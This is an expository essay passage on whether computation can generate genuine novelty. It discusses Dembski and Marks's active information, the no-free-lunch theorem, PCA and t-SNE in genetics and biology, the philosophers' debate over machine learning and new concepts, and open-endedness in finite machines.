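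Marks and Dembski developed a measure of this help. Dembski is a leading figure in the intelligent design movement, which holds that living things show signs of an intelligent designer. A critic, Erik (2007), in *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*, explains that their measures take as given a set of candidates and a fixed part of it, the target. Let p be the probability that one blind guess hits the target, and q the probability that the actual search finds it. The measures are:

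- endogenous information, log₂(1/p), which is the difficulty of the problem for a blind guess
- exogenous information, log₂(1/q), which is the difficulty that remains for the actual search
- active information, log₂(q/p), which is the difference between the two

Suppose exactly one of the trader's loads is best. A blind guess finds it with probability p = 2^−20, so the endogenous information is 20 bits. If the evolutionary algorithm finds it in half of its runs, q is 1/2 and the exogenous information is 1 bit. The active information is the difference, 19 bits.

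Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, argue that even a moderately large search can't succeed without accurate information about the problem. They use active information to measure how much this information contributes. In the trader's case, they would look for the source of the 19 bits in the encoding, the fitness function and the way the program varies its candidates. Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, ask where such information comes from. Dembski still defends the principle. The notes to *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026), an episode of the podcast ID the Future, summarize it as the claim that the information in a search always comes from sources that already existed.

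One of Marks's examples shows how little such information may reveal about the answer. He imagines monkeys typing at random with 26 letters and a space until they produce the 28 characters of "in the beginning God created". The odds against this in one attempt are about 1.2 × 10^40 to one. If the keys come up as often as the letters do in English, the odds fall to about 5.35 × 10^34 to one. The active information is then about 18 bits, although the person who set the frequencies only had to know how common each letter is and need not have seen the phrase. Marks adds that frequencies that help with most English texts can hurt with others, and would make it almost impossible to type *Gadsby*, a novel without the letter e.

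Part of the trader's 19 bits doesn't come from knowledge of the problem either. A blind search that scored 4,000 different loads would have about a 0.4% chance of finding the best one. Those 4,000 attempts account for about 12 of the 19 bits, so the evolutionary algorithm's advantage over this search is only about 7 bits.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The claim that a search needs information about its problem rests on a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. In *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (2006), a paper on Dembski's use of the theorem, the statistician Olle Häggström explains and proves its basic version. He stresses that the theorem concerns an average over all possible fitness functions.

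Suppose every load in the trader's example gets a whole-number score from 0 to 9. There are then 10^1,048,576 possible fitness functions, one for each way to assign the scores. The theorem implies that, on average over all these functions, blind search is as likely as any other algorithm to have found a load with a score of 9 after any given number of attempts, provided neither algorithm scores the same load twice.

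Häggström's proof is short:

1. Choosing one of these functions at random, with equal chances, is the same as rolling a fair ten-sided die separately for each load.
2. The rolls are independent, so the scores an algorithm has already seen give no clue to the score of any other load.
3. Whichever load the algorithm tries next, each score from 0 to 9 has a chance of 1 in 10.
4. So the way an algorithm chooses its next load makes no difference to the scores it can expect.

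Häggström compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled pack of cards laid face down. Finding it takes 26.5 cards on average, whatever order they are turned over in. He thinks this obvious fact is more or less all there is to the theorem, and he criticizes Wolpert and Macready, among others, for exaggerating its importance.

The theorem supports Marks on one important point, that an algorithm can outperform blind search only if it suits some regularity in the fitness function. Häggström agrees, and says that Wolpert and Macready drew the same conclusion, but he disagrees with Dembski about whether the regularity needs a designer.

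### Real problems are not shuffled packs

In his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*, Dembski used the theorem against Darwinian evolution. He argued that natural selection can do no better than blind search unless the fitness function suits it, and that the complexity of living things must therefore already have been in the algorithm or the fitness function. This is a version of the containment claim applied to nature instead of a computer.

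Häggström accepts that blind search would be hopeless. There are about 10^1,800,000,000 DNA sequences up to the length of the human genome, and hardly any of them would produce a living creature. But he shows that the function relating real organisms' DNA to their fitness looks nothing like one chosen at random from all possible functions. In a random function, the fitness of a sequence is unrelated to that of its closest neighbours. Changing a single letter of a healthy person's DNA would then be as bad as assembling a genome at random, and since everyone is born with some mutations, nobody would be alive.

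In reality, similar sequences tend to have similar fitness, which is why small changes can lead to better sequences. Dembski hints that this arrangement would itself need an intelligent designer. Häggström sees it as an example of what scientists find everywhere, that similar causes tend to have similar effects.

The trader's problem has the same property. If two loads differ by one crate, their values differ only by the value of that crate, unless one load is too heavy. This regularity exists because a load's value is the sum of its crates' values. The trader didn't add it to help the search.

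Ashby had calculated how much difference such regularities can make, using the example of a problem with 1,000 components and 100 options for each. Testing every combination would take 100^1,000 tests, far too many for any computer. If a machine can choose each component separately, it needs only 100,000 tests, which would take a little over a day at one test a second. Ashby thought that many social and economic problems can be at least partly broken into smaller ones. He considered chess unusually hard in this respect, because moving one piece by one square can abruptly change the value of a position.

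### Scoring an answer without knowing it

Designers put the answer into some fitness functions but not others. Consider a lock with 20 switches that opens at only one setting. If the only score is whether the lock opens, no method can beat trying one setting after another, which takes about 524,000 attempts on average. If the designer instead writes a fitness function that counts the switches in the right position, 21 attempts are enough to identify the setting. The search starts at any setting, flips each switch in turn, and keeps each flip that raises the score.

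Marks's argument is strongest here, because whoever wrote the second fitness function had to put the combination into it, and the search only reproduced it.

The trader, by contrast, wrote down weights, values and a limit. These determine the best load by simple arithmetic, so it is in the inputs by logical consequence, but she cannot read it off the list. The 19 bits of active information measure how much better the search did than a single blind guess, not how much she knew about the answer, which may have been nothing. A fitness function can single out a solution its author doesn't know, just as three equations determined the answer to Robbins's question for sixty years before anyone found it.

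Marks could reply that the weights and values are information too, and that the search would fail without them. That is true, but a person can supply the inputs an answer comes from without knowing the answer. In the carbon search, the physicists supplied the whole energy model but did not know that it gave very low energies to atoms piled on a single point. Lehman and colleagues conclude that researchers should doubt their own ability to write a correct fitness function and should regularly check what the evolved solutions actually do.

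People can also guide a search by scoring the candidates themselves, but this is slow. Inman Harvey, who works on evolutionary robotics, estimates in notes for a workshop on creativity that evolution can add at most about one bit of useful information per generation. He calls this a rough limit "with lots of small print" in *In Praise of Evolution and Opacity*. At that rate, settling all 20 bits of the trader's string would take at least 20 generations. For machines that have to suit human taste, he suggests evolving a population of automatic critics, which could score millions of candidates, and comparing their scores with human judgements once a day. People would then make 365 corrections a year, which would add relatively few bits.

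Harvey doesn't expect the designers to understand the result. He points out that biologists still struggle to explain how a worm with 302 nerve cells works. Artificial evolution can build machines that are opaque to their designers, such as Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit, which relied on physical peculiarities of a particular chip. Harvey thinks people won't call a machine creative unless it is opaque in this way.

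### AlphaEvolve

More recent systems use a language model to search among computer programs. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, the user supplies a starting program and a test that scores programs automatically. The language model proposes changes to the code, and the best programs become the starting points for further changes.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. Shmuel Winograd had already described a method that takes 48 in 1968, but it works only if a × b always equals b × a, which is true of numbers but not of matrices. AlphaEvolve's method works without this condition, so it can also be used to multiply larger matrices by cutting each into 16 blocks and treating the blocks as entries.

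DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics and reported that the system matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Anyone can check the matrix multiplication result using only school algebra, by multiplying out the 48 products and comparing the sums with the correct entries. The people who wrote the test did not need to know a method with 48 multiplications.

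## Dimensionality reduction and the discovery of new categories

A scientist who uses dimensionality reduction doesn't even have to say what would count as a good answer, as the writer of a fitness function does. The method condenses a large table, such as thousands of measurements on several hundred people, into a picture with a few dimensions, often just two.

Researchers have found things in such pictures that they had not seen in the tables, even though the containment claim looks especially safe here. The program discards most of the table, and by the data processing inequality, the picture can't carry more information about the people than the table did.

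### Principal component analysis on two columns

The oldest and simplest method in common use is principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the direction in which the data vary most. Suppose a biologist measures the length and width of many shells in millimetres and subtracts the average from each column. The covariance matrix of the two columns is

[[2, 1.8], [1.8, 2]].

Each 2 is a variance, the average squared deviation from the mean. The 1.8 is the covariance, the average product of the two deviations, and it is positive because long shells tend to be wide.

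A new axis is a weighted sum, a × length + b × width. The weights must satisfy a² + b² = 1, since otherwise anyone could inflate the variance by choosing bigger weights. The variance along the axis is

2a² + 2b² + 2 × 1.8ab = 2 + 3.6ab.

The rest is short:

1. The product ab is largest when a and b are both 1/√2. It is then 1/2, and the variance is 3.8.
2. It is smallest when a is 1/√2 and b is −1/√2, which gives the axis at right angles to the first. The variance is then 0.2.
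3. These two variances are the eigenvalues of the matrix. They add up to 4, the total variance of the table, so the first axis alone keeps 3.8/4, or 95%.

The biologist can therefore replace two columns with one and lose only 5% of the variance. A shell that is 2 mm longer and 1 mm wider than average gets a score of 3/√2, or about 2.1. From the score alone, she would estimate that the shell is 1.5 mm above average in both dimensions. She has lost the fact that this shell is narrow for its length.

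Most biologists would call the first axis "size" and the second "shape", and the table had no column for either. But containment by concepts requires only that the output can be stated in the inputs' vocabulary, and (length + width)/√2 uses only the two column names and arithmetic. The biologist supplied the word "size". If the same values had been marks in two school subjects, the program would have returned the same numbers, and she would have called the first axis something else.

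### t-SNE and UMAP

PCA can only use straight axes, so separate groups may overlap if no flat view of the data keeps them apart. Two newer methods don't use such axes and are designed to keep neighbouring points together instead.

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) starts by turning the distances in the table into probabilities. Each point gets a high probability of "choosing" a close neighbour and almost none of choosing a distant one. The user sets roughly how many neighbours count, a number called the perplexity. The program then scatters the points on a page, works out similar probabilities from the distances there, and moves the points little by little until the two sets of probabilities match as well as it can make them. It pays a heavy penalty for separating two neighbours, but only a small one for getting the distance between two strangers wrong.

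UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) links each point to a chosen number of nearest neighbours and gives every link a strength. It then pulls linked points together in the plot and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart. t-SNE's probabilities must sum to one across all pairs, so moving one pair changes every other pair's score. UMAP scores each pair separately, which makes it faster on large datasets.

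With either method, a point's position on the page is no longer given by a formula in the original columns. The horizontal axis has no particular meaning, and the distance between two clusters means little. The picture also depends on the settings and the points' starting positions.

### A map of Europe from genetic data

In 2008, John Novembre and colleagues applied PCA to a table of genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans. Each row was a person and each column was a marker, a position in the genome where people commonly differ. The table did not include anyone's country of origin. When the researchers plotted the first two components and coloured each person's point by country, the plot looked like a map of Europe.

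The two components kept only 0.30% and 0.15% of the variance, compared with 95% for the shells. Most genetic differences are between individuals from the same place, and these differences are spread across many axes. A table of 1,378 people has at most 1,377 axes, so an axis with an equal share would keep about 0.07% of the variance, and the first component kept about four times that. Geographic distance slightly shifts the frequencies of many markers, and PCA adds up these shifts, which a person scanning the columns would not have noticed.

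Wang, Zöllner and Rosenberg (2012), in *A Quantitative Comparison of the Similarity between Genes and Geography*, checked the resemblance on nearly the same sample, using 32,991 markers. They shifted, scaled and rotated the genetic plot to fit the real map as closely as possible, then scored the fit, with 1 being perfect. When they left out one population at a time, the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.81. The best fit required rotating the plot about 73 degrees clockwise, which they could only work out by using the map, because PCA does not determine which direction is north.

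Other samples gave similar results. *Genetic Structure of Europeans*, a study of 3,112 people, found that the first two components follow geography, with Finland, the Baltic region and Italy at the corners of a triangle. The pattern holds even within one small country. In *Project MinE*, a genetic study of the nerve disease ALS, the first component accounted for 55% of the variance in latitude among Dutch participants, and the second for 24% of the variance in longitude. With 20 components and rarer genetic variants included, half of the predicted birthplaces were within 36 km of the real ones.

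The fit depends on who is in the sample. For 23 populations in sub-Saharan Africa, Wang and colleagues got a score of 0.79. It fell to 0.55 when they added four hunter-gatherer populations and the Mbororo Fulani, a group of nomadic herders, because these groups differ so much from the others that the main axes mostly reflected those differences.

The geographic pattern was in the genetic table in the sense that anyone with the table and enough patience could have calculated it, but even specialists had not foreseen it. Drineas, Lewis and Paschou called the correlation with people's reported ancestry "surprising" in *Inferring Geographic Coordinates of Origin for Europeans Using Small Panels* (2010).

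### Materials that nobody had reported yet

In the second example, the computation produced a list of possible discoveries. In 2019, Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a small neural network on the abstracts of materials-science papers. As the network learned to predict which words occur near each other, it assigned each word a vector, which is a fairly short list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so each vector is a compressed record of all the contexts in which its word appeared.

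The names of materials are words, so they have vectors too. The researchers ranked materials by how close their vectors were to the vector for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn a difference in temperature into electricity. Then they looked at the high-ranking materials that nobody had yet reported as thermoelectric.

To test the method, they trained the network only on abstracts published before a given cut-off date, then checked its top 50 candidates against the later literature. Scientists had reported between about 20% and 45% of the 50 as thermoelectric in the following 3 to 18 years, depending on the cut-off.

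This test is good evidence that the abstracts held clues nobody had put together. But a material counts as a hit when scientists publish on it, so the ranking may partly predict what scientists will try next rather than which materials work. For the same reason, some of the misses may be good materials that nobody has tested. Making and measuring the top candidates would show how well the ranking predicts which materials work.

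The network gave the researchers a new list of materials, but not a new category. The researchers chose the word "thermoelectric", and the materials already had names.

### Clusters in pure noise

These methods can also produce patterns when there is nothing to find. The simplest case is k-means, a popular clustering method that sorts points into as many groups as the user asks for. If the user draws a thousand numbers from a single bell curve and asks for two groups, k-means splits the numbers near their average. The group averages lie about 0.8 standard deviations on either side of it, and the split accounts for 2/π, or 64%, of the variance. Someone who saw only that percentage might well conclude that the data contained two distinct groups.

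PCA has a milder form of the problem. Suppose 400 people each have 100 unrelated measurements with a variance of 1. Every direction has the same variance in the population, but by a standard result on random matrices, the largest eigenvalue in a sample of this size will be about 2.25 and the smallest about 0.25. This makes the first axis seem nine times as important as the last. PCA describes this sample correctly, but a new sample of 400 people would give a different first axis.

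A t-SNE plot can show clusters that aren't in the data. At most three points on a page can all be equally far apart. In a table with 100 columns of noise, nearly all points are about equally far apart (two random points are about 14 units from each other, give or take 1), so no flat picture can show the distances faithfully. t-SNE still treats some points as neighbours. At a low perplexity, it keeps a few accidental neighbours close to each point and places the rest with little constraint, so the plot fills with small, distinct clumps.

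Biologists often use t-SNE or UMAP to plot single cells by the activity of thousands of genes, and look for cell types among the clumps. *Compression As Understanding*, a newsletter essay on machine learning in biology, warns that clustering always returns groups, whether or not they are biologically real. The essay calls for evidence beyond the plot. If researchers divide patients into subtypes this way, for example, the subtypes should predict treatment response better than the uncompressed data do.

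The containment claim correctly explains these artefacts. The output has structure that the data lack, but that structure came from an input the analyst had forgotten to count. The bell curve yielded two groups, for example, because somebody asked for two.

One useful check is to shuffle each column of the table separately, which keeps all the values but breaks any relation between the columns. A pattern that remains after shuffling didn't come from those relations. For the shells, the covariance would drop from 1.8 to about zero and both eigenvalues would be close to 2, so the best axis would keep about 50% of the variance instead of 95%.

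### Gradients without migrations

A pattern can also pass every test of this kind and still mislead people about its cause. Well before 2008, the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues had used PCA on European genes and found smooth gradients across the continent. They interpreted these as traces of ancient expansions, when populations grew and spread. *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios*, a review, describes how Novembre and Matthew Stephens challenged this interpretation by showing that similar gradients can appear without any expansion if people mostly have children with others who live nearby.

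An example with three villages in a row shows why. Suppose that gene frequencies have a variance of 1 in each village, a covariance of 0.5 between neighbours, and a covariance of 0.25 between the two ends. After subtracting the average of the three villages, PCA gives a main axis that runs from one end village to the other, with the middle one at zero, and accounts for 64% of the remaining variance. On a map this looks just like the trail of a migration, although the example assumes none.

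Real expansions don't necessarily produce the expected gradient along their route either. The same review reports that when Olivier François and colleagues simulated the first farmers spreading across Europe, the gradients often ran at right angles to the direction the farmers had moved.

Ancient DNA has since given a more complicated history. According to *Genome-wide insights into the genetic history of human populations*, all modern Europeans descend from three ancestral sources, not two, and later migrations have largely obscured the early events. The gradients PCA found were in the data, but PCA provided no evidence for or against the interpretation that expansions had produced them.

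### Ratti's three grades of novelty

Philosophers of science have argued about whether machine learning can ever do more than this, that is, whether it can lead to a new concept and not just new facts stated in old concepts. Ratti (2020), in *What Kind of Novelties Can Machine Learning Possibly Generate?*, takes the case of molecular biology and puts novelty into three grades:

1. A result adds one more model to a family that biologists already accept. For example, it might suggest that another gene takes part in a known kind of mechanism.
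2. A result shows that a family of models needs changing, for instance because the mechanism works differently from how biologists thought.
3. A result changes the background theory, the concepts biologists use to describe what they study.

He denies that machine learning can reach the third grade. In supervised learning, people label the training examples, so the program can only find more cases of what the labels already describe. In unsupervised learning, the program groups unlabeled examples itself. But a group is just a set of points until a biologist interprets it, and she can only interpret it with the concepts she has.

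Ratti thinks the second grade is possible in principle but not in practice. When a program returns something unexpected, biologists use existing theory to decide whether to trust it, so they are likely to reject results that would lead them to revise the theory. That leaves the first grade, which Ratti still finds valuable because a program can go through the hypotheses that a theory implies more systematically and with less bias than people do.

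This is the containment claim in its conceptual sense, limited to one science and with reasons attached.

Florian Boge made a related argument in 2022 about deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Such a network can predict well even though its internal numbers have no assigned meaning and nobody knows which features of the data it relies on. To learn about the world from it, scientists need concepts for its inputs and outputs, and enough background knowledge to connect the two. In a field with little background theory, they may make a discovery and be unable to understand it. Boge allows that a network might prompt a radical change of concepts, but he thinks that would take people with the right unusual ideas. In another paper, he calls the gap between scientific success and human understanding the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed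 to do arithmetic but was really watching its questioners.

### Champion's reply

Champion, in *Strong Novelty Regained*, finds a common pattern in both positions and calls it the Concept-free Design Argument. In outline:

1. Strong novelty means a change in how scientists conceptualize phenomena.
2. If people use existing concepts of the phenomena to design a model, the model won't lead to significant conceptual change.
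3. So design choices that build in existing concepts limit strong novelty.

She rejects both premises. Against premise 2, she argues that people can label something without understanding it. Her example is a neural network trained to predict where an earthquake's aftershocks would strike. The labels were old and simple, since each place either had an aftershock or didn't, but scientists lacked a good account of how aftershocks depend on the main shock. Given one place with an aftershock and one without, the network ranked the place with the aftershock higher about 85% of the time, compared with 58% for the existing theory and 50% for guessing. The researchers then studied the network's predictions and found three physical quantities that explained nearly all the variation in them.

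Whether this refutes premise 2 depends on what a concept is. If concepts are a vocabulary, nothing changed, because "aftershock" and the three quantities were already in use. Champion prefers a richer view from the philosopher Paul Thagard, on which a concept also includes its typical cases, its relations to other concepts and the rules of inference it appears in. On that view, seismologists who learn a new rule about aftershocks have changed their concept of an aftershock, at least a little. Ratti could fairly reply that this makes conceptual change very easy to achieve.

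Champion uses a better counterexample for a different purpose. Mario Krenn and colleagues wrote a program that searched for new experiments in quantum optics by combining standard parts such as crystals, prisms and beam splitters. They were looking for entangled states with many dimensions, where entangled means that the properties of several particles are linked. The program could use two crystals, each thought to produce pairs of photons entangled in three dimensions, so they expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. The program found an arrangement with ten. The researchers then worked out that the two crystals could fire together in a way they had not counted. They named the idea "entanglement by path identity" and later used it in other experiments.

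Every part in that search already had a name, yet the result led physicists to a concept they had not been using. The idea had some precedent, since a related technique from 1991 was in use elsewhere in optics, and the physicists formed the concept, not the program. But the search is still a counterexample to premise 2, the claim that a model built on existing concepts won't even stimulate conceptual change.

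Champion argues against premise 1 that a result can matter a great deal to science without introducing a new concept. It may overturn a confident belief, as the ten-dimensional state did. It may narrow down a question on which nobody had a confident belief, as with the aftershocks. Or it may reveal a truth nobody had thought of. Tshitoyan's materials are another example, although Champion says that theory had already shaped the data, which were scientists' own papers.

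She also thinks her opponents confuse whether machines can automate science with whether they can advance it. Even if Ratti is right that a program can't complete a conceptual change alone, scientists who use one may still end up with different concepts.

Ratti's position has since changed on one point. *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* (Termine, Ratti and Facchini, 2025) argues that people can build and train a model without any theory of the field it will be used in, but that using the model in science does depend on such theory. The labels therefore matter less than in his earlier account, and the person who interprets the result matters more.

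### What the person who names a cluster adds

In one sense, any grouping that clustering produces could already be described in terms of its inputs. There are about 6 × 10^29 ways to divide 100 people into two groups, and anyone can describe each of them by listing who belongs where. But a biologist can't tell from a list of every division which one deserves a name. A clustering program picks one, and if it has worked, it picked that one because of something in the data.

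The person then has to say what the group is. *Revealing the recent demographic history of Europe via haplotype sharing*, a study of British genetic data, sorted people of European ancestry into 41 clusters by the stretches of DNA they shared. To interpret the clusters, the researchers looked up which regions the members came from and compared the clusters with reference samples from known populations. The program had not used that information to form the clusters. Similarly, nobody could have recognized Europe in Novembre's plot without knowing where the people came from and what Europe looks like.

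Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan tried to find out how much of a discovery comes from the interpreter. Champion describes their study of more than 50,000 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where judges decided whether to detain defendants before trial. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a model to predict the judges' decisions, partly from the defendants' photographs. Then they made pairs of artificial faces that were as alike as possible, except that the model gave one a much higher chance of detention. They asked people to describe the difference between the faces.

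The researchers chose people with no expertise so that specialist knowledge wouldn't influence the descriptions. These descriptions suggested that defendants who looked "well-groomed" or "heavy-faced" were more likely to go free. A second group rated real photographs for these features, and the ratings showed the same link. The model's predictions also fitted the judges' decisions better than all the facial traits from earlier research combined.

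Here it is fairly clear that the interpreters supplied two ordinary descriptions they had known for years, while the link between those descriptions and judges' decisions came from the model and the data. As far as Ludwig and Mullainathan could tell, nobody had considered that link before. If people can interpret a pattern with old words and still learn something from it, then Ratti is right that interpretation needs existing concepts but wrong if he thinks this makes the result unimportant.

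His argument is stronger when no ordinary word fits the category. Astronomers led by Tanuka Chattopadhyay started from 49 measured properties of galaxies, reduced them to a smaller set of components and used k-means to sort the galaxies into ten new classes. A layperson can't look at class seven and say what it is. According to *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022), people may need a theory of the very subject the output was supposed to clarify before they can translate it into scientific concepts. An astronomer who uses the old theory to interpret the classes may explain away whatever is new in them.

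But an astronomer can test a class before she understands it. To call a group of galaxies a class is to predict that new galaxies will fall into it and that its members will be alike in ways nobody used to form it. The second prediction fails for the halves of the bell curve, because knowing which half a number is in doesn't help predict anything else about it. If both predictions hold for the galaxy classes, astronomers have a reason to keep each category and look for an explanation, even if they can only refer to it by number for some years.

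## Whether a program's set of possible outputs can grow

The program that sorted galaxies into ten classes had a closed output space because it could only give each galaxy a number from one to ten, no matter how new the classes were to astronomers. An output space is open only if the program or its surroundings can add new kinds of output during the run. A short argument suggests that no isolated computer can have an open output space.

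### A machine with a fixed memory must halt or repeat

Suppose a deterministic computer has m bits of memory, including its disk, and receives nothing from outside while it runs.

1. Each bit is 0 or 1, so the memory has at most 2^m possible states.
2. Each state determines the next one.
3. If the machine is still running after 2^m steps, it has been in at least one state twice.
4. After the second visit it does exactly what it did after the first, so it goes round the same loop forever.

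Everything it prints from then on repeats too.

Programs with little memory can reach this limit in practice. A random number generator with a 32-bit state must repeat after at most 4,294,967,296 numbers. A computer that draws a billion numbers a second generates that many in about four seconds.

A gigabyte is 8 billion bits, which allows about 10^2,408,239,965 states. A machine that had taken a billion steps every second since the universe began would have taken about 4 × 10^26 steps. Even 89 bits of memory, a little over 11 bytes, have more states than that. A badly written program may still fall into a loop within a microsecond, but it will never loop because it has used up all the states of a gigabyte of memory.

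*Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) conjectures that no finite discrete system can be open-ended in theory, because it can reach a barrier that only outside intervention would remove. The paper calls a system "effectively open-ended" if it still has room for new kinds of things.

They also describe a limit that a computer could reach much sooner. They picture small units combining into larger units, which combine into still larger ones, as cells form animals and animals form societies. If each unit consists of ten from the level below and the lowest units are single bits, a gigabyte holds only eight units at the ninth level above the bits and none at the tenth.

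### Unlimited memory and answers that are never final

The argument doesn't apply to a machine that gets more memory whenever it runs out. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has an unlimited tape, so it can count upwards forever without repeating a state. Its set of possible outputs is infinite but still fixed, because its alphabet determines in advance which strings it could print.

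According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything that any step-by-step procedure can compute. In *From the Closed Classical Algorithmic Universe to an Open World*, Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic (2012) say that this thesis closes the "algorithmic universe", their name for all existing and possible algorithms. They reject the thesis but acknowledge that it is generally accepted.

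Their main examples of more powerful procedures are inductive Turing machines, which take the same steps as ordinary ones but need not halt to give a result. The result is whatever the output eventually settles on. Such a machine could determine whether any given program halts, which no ordinary Turing machine can do for every program. It writes "no", starts running the program, and changes the answer to "yes" if the program stops. The answer it settles on is always correct, but someone who reads "no" can't tell whether it will change.

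Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic point out that operating systems and networks also give their results while running. But an ordinary Turing machine could print the same sequence of answers at every step. Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic have changed the definition of a result, and someone with limited time to read the output gets nothing that was unavailable before.

### Input from the surroundings

The other way to avoid the argument's conclusion is to let the program take input from outside. In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (2016), Adams, Zenil and colleagues tested this with elementary cellular automata, the rows of 0s and 1s that Finzi and colleagues used to train networks. They paired one row, called the organism, with another, called the environment. The environment followed a fixed rule, while the organism's rule could change at every step,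 depending on both rows and on its current rule.

An organism counted as open-ended if its states or its rules went longer without repeating than those of any isolated row of the same width could, and if no fixed rule would produce its history. By this definition, no isolated row could count as open-ended.

With an organism of four cells and an environment of ten, 9.65% of the sampled runs met both conditions. An isolated row of four cells must repeat within 16 steps, and these organisms went longer without repeating. But the whole system must still repeat within 4,194,304 steps, because the two rows and the eight-bit rule together contain only 22 bits. *The Effects of Interaction Functions Between Two Cellular Automata* (2020) makes a similar point about life, which seems to evolve open-endedly inside a larger system that may not be open-ended.

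Adams and colleagues also tried changing the rule at random. The share of open-ended runs fell from 7.42% with three cells to 0.00047% with seven. When the rule depended on the states of both the organism and its environment, and the environment was two and a half times as wide as the organism, the share fell only from 28.14% to 5.34%. They conclude that this second mechanism keeps working as systems grow, although tests with at most seven cells are limited evidence for that.

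In all these runs, a four-cell organism still had only 16 possible states. The environment made it go through those states in new orders but did not add any.

### A drawing program that writes its own subroutines

Whether a program's set of possible outputs can grow also depends on what counts as a new kind of output. Suppose a program draws by moving a pen over squared paper. It has two commands: F draws a line one square long, and R turns the pen 90 degrees to the right. The program can also name a sequence of commands, creating a subroutine, and later use that name as a command. For example, SIDE could stand for FFFFF, and BOX for four SIDEs with an R after each.

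Suppose a drawing must use exactly ten commands. With only F and R, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences. After the program writes eight subroutines, it has ten commands to choose from and 10^10 possible sequences, though many produce the same drawing. The set of reachable drawings has grown, because a single BOX draws 20 squares of line, which no sequence of ten Fs and Rs can do.

If there is no limit on length, however, the subroutines add no new possible outputs, because anyone can replace each subroutine's name with its definition until only Fs and Rs are left.

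#### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, describes three kinds of creativity in the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?*. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an existing style of thinking. Transformational creativity changes the style itself, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before.

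She gives examples of programs that seem to do each of these. JAPE makes puns by filling joke templates with items from a network of over 30,000. AARON produces thousands of drawings in one style. Some evolutionary programs change their own rules, and the resulting images can look unrelated to the ones they came from.

By Boden's account, the drawing program explores when it tries a new sequence. Adding BOX transforms the space if we describe the space as everything that ten Fs and Rs can draw, but it is more exploration if we allow any number of Fs and Rs.

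Alan Bundy, an artificial intelligence researcher, raised this problem in a comment on Boden's essay. Rugby players explore the rules when they invent tactics, and the sport's governing board transforms the rules when it amends them. But the board is also exploring a larger space of possible rules. Bundy added that a programmer has usually built this larger space already, so the computer only explores it. Boden agreed that the distinction between exploring and transforming isn't sharp, but replied that a programmer arguably doesn't define the larger space if it evolves.

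#### Cariani's new primitives

Peter Cariani, a theorist of adaptive systems, makes a stricter distinction between recombining the basic elements a system already has and gaining new ones. By this standard, BOX is only a recombination, because subroutines made of Fs and Rs can draw only horizontal and vertical lines. To draw a diagonal, the program needs a new primitive, such as an eighth-turn, which someone or something else has to supply.

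Many programs that evolve robots only recombine parts they are given. According to *Metasensor* (2024), evolving a robot's sensors often means choosing a combination from the designer's library.

#### Variation, innovation and emergence

Banzhaf and colleagues define novelty relative to a model, which describes the system, and a meta-model, which contains the concepts used to write that description. Variation is a change the model already covers, such as a variable going from 4 to 5. Innovation requires a change to the model, for instance because a new species has appeared. Emergence requires a new concept in the meta-model. Banzhaf and colleagues count only innovation and emergence as open-ended.

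Suppose we describe the drawing program using single commands and have no concept of a subroutine. Its first subroutine counts as emergence, because we must add the concept to describe it. The next one counts as innovation, because we already have the concept but this subroutine is new. If we had described everything as sequences of Fs and Rs, both would count as variation.

An observer's description of what a program does can grow while the program stays the same. Banzhaf and colleagues show this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. People who watch it notice patterns that oscillate and others that glide across the grid, and they have arranged such patterns into a working Turing machine. They need new terms at each stage, but the rule for a single cell never changes. A program can also add some of these descriptions itself,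 if it recognizes a new pattern and writes code to represent it.

#### Novelty and learnability

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define openness by what an observer can predict. The system produces a series of artifacts, such as drawings. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the artifacts up to time t. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold for the expected error, E:

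- Novelty: for every t and every T after t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Something harder to predict is always still to come.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the past always helps.

A television that shows random noise does not meet the novelty criterion, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, no later picture is harder to predict than the others. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, it does not meet the learnability criterion, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

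The drawing program fails if it writes subroutines at random, for much the same reason the noisy television does. It also fails if each subroutine just runs the previous one twice, since an observer soon expects lines of 2, 4, 8 and 16 squares. It passes only while later drawings build on earlier ones in ways the observer can learn from but hasn't yet worked out.

An isolated computer must eventually repeat itself. An observer who has seen the whole loop and can remember it will then predict everything afterwards without error. Hughes and colleagues therefore allow a system to count as open-ended up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

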